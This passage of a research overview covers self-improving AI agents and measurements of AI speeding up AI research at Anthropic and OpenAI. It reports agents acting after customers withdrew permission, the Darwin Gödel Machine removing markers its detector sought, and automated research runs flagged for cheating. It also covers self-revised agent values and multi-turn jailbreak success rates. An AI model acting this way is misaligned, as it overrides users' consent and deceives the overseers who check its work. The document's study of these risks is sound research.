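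Systems that keep an archive can continue to favour an unsafe version because of its old score. Zhang and colleagues showed this with OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and with the selection functions of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one history, a version from round 3 remained the top choice through round 100, although the archive contained correct versions from rounds 9 and 13. Once the researchers updated the scores, the system chose the version from round 13 before the model had made any new edit. All 22 affected archives contained a correct alternative.

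Which version the system rechecks also matters. In the initial study, rechecking only the versions used as starting points for edits still left an unsafe program in use in 22 of 72 histories. Rechecking the version about to run left none that failed the tests used for selection. In two histories, however, the program failed on new combinations of events, so rechecking can miss failures that the selection tests don't cover.

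The second comparison covers situations like the consent case, in which the current program and every proposal fail. Returning to the original program worked in all 14 cases, but this was largely guaranteed because the original was known to be correct. In practice, a system needs a procedure for this situation before it occurs. When the rules change, even the original may fail, and in that case Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing until some version passes.

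More surprisingly, in the third comparison the models repaired far more programs when they edited the original code instead of the failed code, even though they got the same information about what had gone wrong. The failed code may have led them to make another version of the same mistake. Stronger models benefited little, if at all, from starting with the original. Given the same 42 failed programs, Sol left none unsafe either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe when it edited the failed code and none when it edited the original.

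Thorough testing preserved most of the benefit of improvement. In the main study of 288 histories, selecting for low cost with limited early tests saved an average of 61% of running costs but left 65 programs unsafe. Using the full tests from the beginning saved 43%, and every program ended fully correct. If each version handled only one batch of work, the testing cost more than the improvements saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost was about 63% of the original.

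These results come from artificial tasks with tests that the researchers assume are correct. Zhang and colleagues got a less worrying result in a more natural setting, simulated airline and retail conversations, where they checked how often agents proposed an action after the customer had withdrawn permission. When four neutral exchanges followed the withdrawal, agents did so 42 times in 224 before the self-improvement rounds and 40 times after six rounds. The rounds did not detectably worsen the unsafe behaviour, which was already present at the start.

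### Values in an agent's instructions

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) studied how a short statement of values affects the code an agent builds over many rounds. They ran Claude Opus 5 on six programming tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the number game 2048. They did ten runs per task for each set of values, and each run had 15 rounds of up to 30 minutes. The agent improved a program for the task, and only the code, tools and notes it saved carried over to the next round.

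The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" favoured bold changes, while its opposite, "conservation", favoured caution. Other statements expressed self-enhancement and its opposite, self-transcendence. One control group received no values, and another received an unrelated text of similar length. The system restored the values and a set of safety rules at the start of every round, so the agent couldn't change them.

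Agents with openness values scored higher than agents with no values, and agents with conservation values scored lower. When scores were measured relative to each task's average, a random openness run beat a random conservation run about 79% of the time. The difference varied widely by task. Every openness run beat every conservation run on one contest problem, but there was almost no difference on 2048. The unrelated text had little effect overall, so the content of the values seems to have mattered more than their length.

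The values also affected the code. Openness led to longer, more complex programs, and conservation to shorter ones. Programs written under different values started out similar and grew further apart over the rounds, as we would expect from inheritance. Each round builds on earlier choices that the values influenced, and removing the statement of values would not undo those choices.

Liang and colleagues then let agents revise their own values on the contest problem. The performance differences between the value groups shrank to about a third of their former size, with openness agents doing worse than before and conservation agents doing better. In a preliminary analysis, most of the revised value statements had become specific to the task and grown to several times their original length.

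The agents thus turned general principles into task-specific advice. This is consistent with the formal argument that agents preserve their goals, because a paragraph in an instruction file may not be an agent's ultimate goal. A safety principle could change in the same way, but this experiment didn't test one. It measured scores and code, and for revised values it did so on only one task. A higher score or a bolder program is not in itself safer or less safe.

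### Improvement that makes a model safer

A loop can also select for safety. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built one that works in four steps:

1. Automated attackers try to get harmful answers from the current model, and the system records their successes.
2. The system uses these records in small training trials to compare ways of making the model safer.
3. It runs the most promising methods at full scale and adjusts them according to the results.
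4. It adopts the safest new model among those that still follow instructions well and don't refuse too many harmless requests. If none qualifies, it keeps the current model and stops.

The loop is bounded because only the model under repair changes, while the search procedure and the tests stay fixed. It also compares each candidate's other abilities with those of the original model, not just the previous version, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each round could reduce the previous version's ability by 2%, the model could lose 18% over ten rounds, but a limit of 2% below the original caps the total loss at 2% for any number of rounds.

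Zheng and colleagues tested four models against an attack not used in training, in which the attacker adapts over several turns of conversation. The attack's average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Among the leading commercial and open models they tested, the lowest rate was 56.7%, for GPT-5.6 Luna. Because the attack was not used in training, it is unlikely that the four models had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. But nearly a third of the attacks still worked, and the test covered harmful answers in conversation, not what an agent does with tools.

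ReSI's results are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues because the two loops select for different things. SE-Agent kept whatever helped it repair software and did not consider its refusals when choosing. ReSI chose models mainly for safety and treated other abilities as constraints. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that selection makes the difference, since their programs ended up safe when the full permission tests decided which versions could run. However, a system selected for safety can learn to pass the test without becoming safer, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector looked for.

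Stroganov found that models kept writing about the same few values, but this is also compatible with drift, because the finding concerned the wording of prompts, not behaviour. SE-Agent, for example, refused far fewer requests once it had its notes, but it might still have described itself as careful and honest if asked.

### What an experiment without a task would add

Of these studies, only Stroganov's had no assigned task. Liang and colleagues set six tasks, Zhang and colleagues asked for cheaper or clearer code, and ReSI's task was safety. The systems Shao and colleagues tested all worked towards a measure of success chosen by a designer. Absolute-Zero came closest to having no task, since it invented its own problems, but its training still rewarded it for solving them.

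It is unclear whether drift requires a score. One small result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that it doesn't require pressure to cut costs, and that careless editing by a weaker model may be enough. They told Qwen3 Coder only to make the consent program clearer, and ignored cost when choosing among the versions that passed. All six histories still ended with an unsafe program. Under the same conditions, Sonnet 4.5 made unsafe changes in four of its six histories but later repaired them, and GPT-5.6 Sol made none.

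A direct test would give copies of one agent the same tools and number of rounds. One group would have a benchmark score to raise, another only the instruction to become better, and a third no goal. The experimenters would measure refusals and respect for permissions before and after the rounds, without letting the results influence which changes survive. If only the group with a benchmark became less safe, selection for performance would be the likely cause. If safety declined equally in all three groups, the cause would more likely be self-modification itself or the accumulation of notes and code. A fourth group that made no changes would show how much the measurements vary by chance.

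Agents without a task would also have to decide for themselves whether being better includes being safe. An experiment could count how often agents check unprompted that they still refuse dangerous requests, as GPT-5.1 did in Stroganov's runs. It could also test whether the agents that check are still safer ten rounds later than those that don't.

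## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

The self-improvement that people fear would involve a whole company, including its researchers, data centres and unreleased models. An experiment in which an agent revises its own harness for thirty hours reproduces very little of that. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, and outside researchers have checked some of Anthropic's. These figures come from the real process, but they are hard to interpret because the companies are also hiring people, buying computers and changing their methods.

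### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic itself supplied every figure in this table:

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, 90% in September 2026 |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | 45 times as much in the third quarter |
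| Success rate on the most open-ended programming work | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

Most of these values come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The September share of code and the 45-fold figure are from the company's IPO prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The last row comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on how it measures the pace of AI development.

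The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A quarter later the increase was 45-fold, more than five times as large, and the company's research is very unlikely to have sped up that much in between.

A Claude model also judged whether each programming session had succeeded, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. If these models began giving higher ratings to the same work, the results would look the same as if Claude had become more capable. People still supervised the work that Claude "led".

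In the speed-up test, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. This test is cleaner because it measures running time and rejects programs that fail fixed checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up on this test doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast. People choose the goal and the measure, as they do in scored self-improvement.

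### From faster coding to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from the eightfold rise in code and assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old. He concludes, under several economic models, that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that faster engineering multiplies the speed of overall AI progress by only about 1.2. The gap between these estimates is smaller than it looks, because Kwa is estimating researchers' output rather than how fast the models improve.

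An example with partly invented numbers shows how a large gain in coding speed can become a small gain in overall progress. Suppose coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The same work then takes 0.475 of the time (0.4 + 0.6/8), making the researcher 2.1 times as fast. Algorithmic progress speeds up less, because experiments also need computers. If doubling researchers' speed raises algorithmic progress by only 40%, a 2.1-fold gain raises it by about 45%. According to the essay, better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and more computing power and data account for the rest. At 70%, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast (0.7 × 1.45 + 0.3).

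Staff surveys do little to narrow the range. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) raised similar concerns about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

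In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model by October reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

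### Who chooses the next step

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. To test this judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then judged whether the tested model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

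Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time, a difference slightly larger than chance would normally produce. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model working alone would face both kinds of occasion and would not know which kind it was facing.

OpenAI also leaves the direction of research to people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

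Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, by the calculation used earlier for uneventful results. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach to the question. But they knew the subject well enough to notice when a result was technically competent but not worth publishing, which an automatic test could easily miss.

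Agents do much better when people supply a score. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, no better than the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, as good as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

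In Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers, AI systems worked on making other AI systems behave as people intend. Checks flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, or about 2.4%, for cheating. This count excludes any cheating the checks missed. Even a low rate matters if a company keeps only the best-scoring results, because successful cheating raises the score.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

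Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on agents, and held about 15 interviews. METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

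METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen before and since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
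| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working autonomously. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

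Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a real danger, but the company decides what to withhold and, as McCandlish acknowledged, it also has commercial reasons for secrecy.

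METR might have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have risen further in recent months. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

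### A steeper line or a compounding one

A doubled pace is not enough to show that gains compound. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and have gained 20 points a year since. On a graph, the line since then would be steeper but still straight, and adopting useful tools once could produce that. If each generation of models sped up the next one further, the line would keep getting steeper, but a year is a short time to see that.

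AI progress has sped up before without requiring AI to do the research. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two separate straight lines predicted the data best, and the change seemed to come from reasoning models.

The lower figure for all developers also makes METR's result harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would change its measured acceleration. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case scores are not quite comparable across companies.

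A company could get closer to the swap test by giving similar research teams the same starting model and computing budget, but giving one team the newest AI tools and another only tools from a year ago. If the team with newer tools built better models, and its advantage grew with the next generation of tools, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding than a trend line. The experiment would be expensive, and each team's luck and skill would affect the result.

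Anthropic thinks compounding gains are likely. It argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, which Claude now does well. It adds that even if people always had to choose the direction, each person could direct much more work. It also suggests that research judgement may improve as other abilities have. Anthropic acknowledges that speeding up one part of a process often moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. A doubled pace would not be enough to meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires each gain to lead to another at least as large.

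Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models can write more code and do better on standard tests without becoming much more useful for the work that would speed up their own development.

METR published its estimate after Naam wrote, and its evidence included models that outsiders had not seen. That evidence counts against the argument that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace, which thezvi concedes one could still make from public models alone. It doesn't fully answer Naam's objection, which is about actual research, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Anthropic's own results on choosing a next step have improved, but they cover selected moments and rely on a Claude judge.

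### What would cross a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

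To show that a model could replace its staff, Anthropic would have to give the model whole projects, including the choice of problem, and have experts judge the results. The share of code the model writes would not be enough evidence.

Showing that progress has doubled requires a measure of progress, a baseline and an estimate of how much AI contributed. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If scores rise by 19 points a year, the pace is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points but only about 1.6 times a baseline of 12. The policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic observed without much help from AI, so an unusually slow earlier period would be a poor baseline.

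In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so this estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

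The people with access to the evidence did not all agree on whether the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed it. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public findings for October that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

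On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only that model.

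Forecasts are a sensible way to get early warning, because benchmarks show a speed-up only after the research behind it has been done. Anthropic has admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't assess a forecast without its data, and Zinner points out that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

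At this stage, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to strengthen security and systematically test its models' alignment. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them unilaterally.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions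 may change.

By these definitions, progress at twice its earlier pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but still be far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI's "research intern" is more relevant to the "High" level. To test whether the model has the effect described in "High", OpenAI could compare researchers who use it with similar researchers who have the tools of 2024, and have the work judged by people who don't know which tools each researcher used.

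The tests may also become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR on 20 November 2026 that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### What an experiment without a task could add

An experiment without a task can't show that a company's progress has doubled, because the agent has no research staff to assist and only a tiny fraction of a company's computing power. The Qwen agent of Qu and colleagues gained in some abilities and lost in others, but this is weak evidence about a company that runs many copies of a stronger model and has people to choose among the results.

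Experiments on agents told only to improve themselves are more relevant to whether a model could replace researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measure work that people direct, while an agent with no assigned task has to choose its own direction. METR's finding that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers describes how the company works now, but doesn't establish what its models would do if nobody directed them.

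A company could repeat the experiment with each new model, keeping the tools, budget and hidden tests fixed and doing enough runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Experts could judge the agents' choice of projects without knowing which model had made it. If newer models chose better projects and abandoned failed ones sooner, human judgement would be getting easier to replace. If they kept accepting changes that made them worse, automated research would still depend on outside checks, however quickly the models wrote code.
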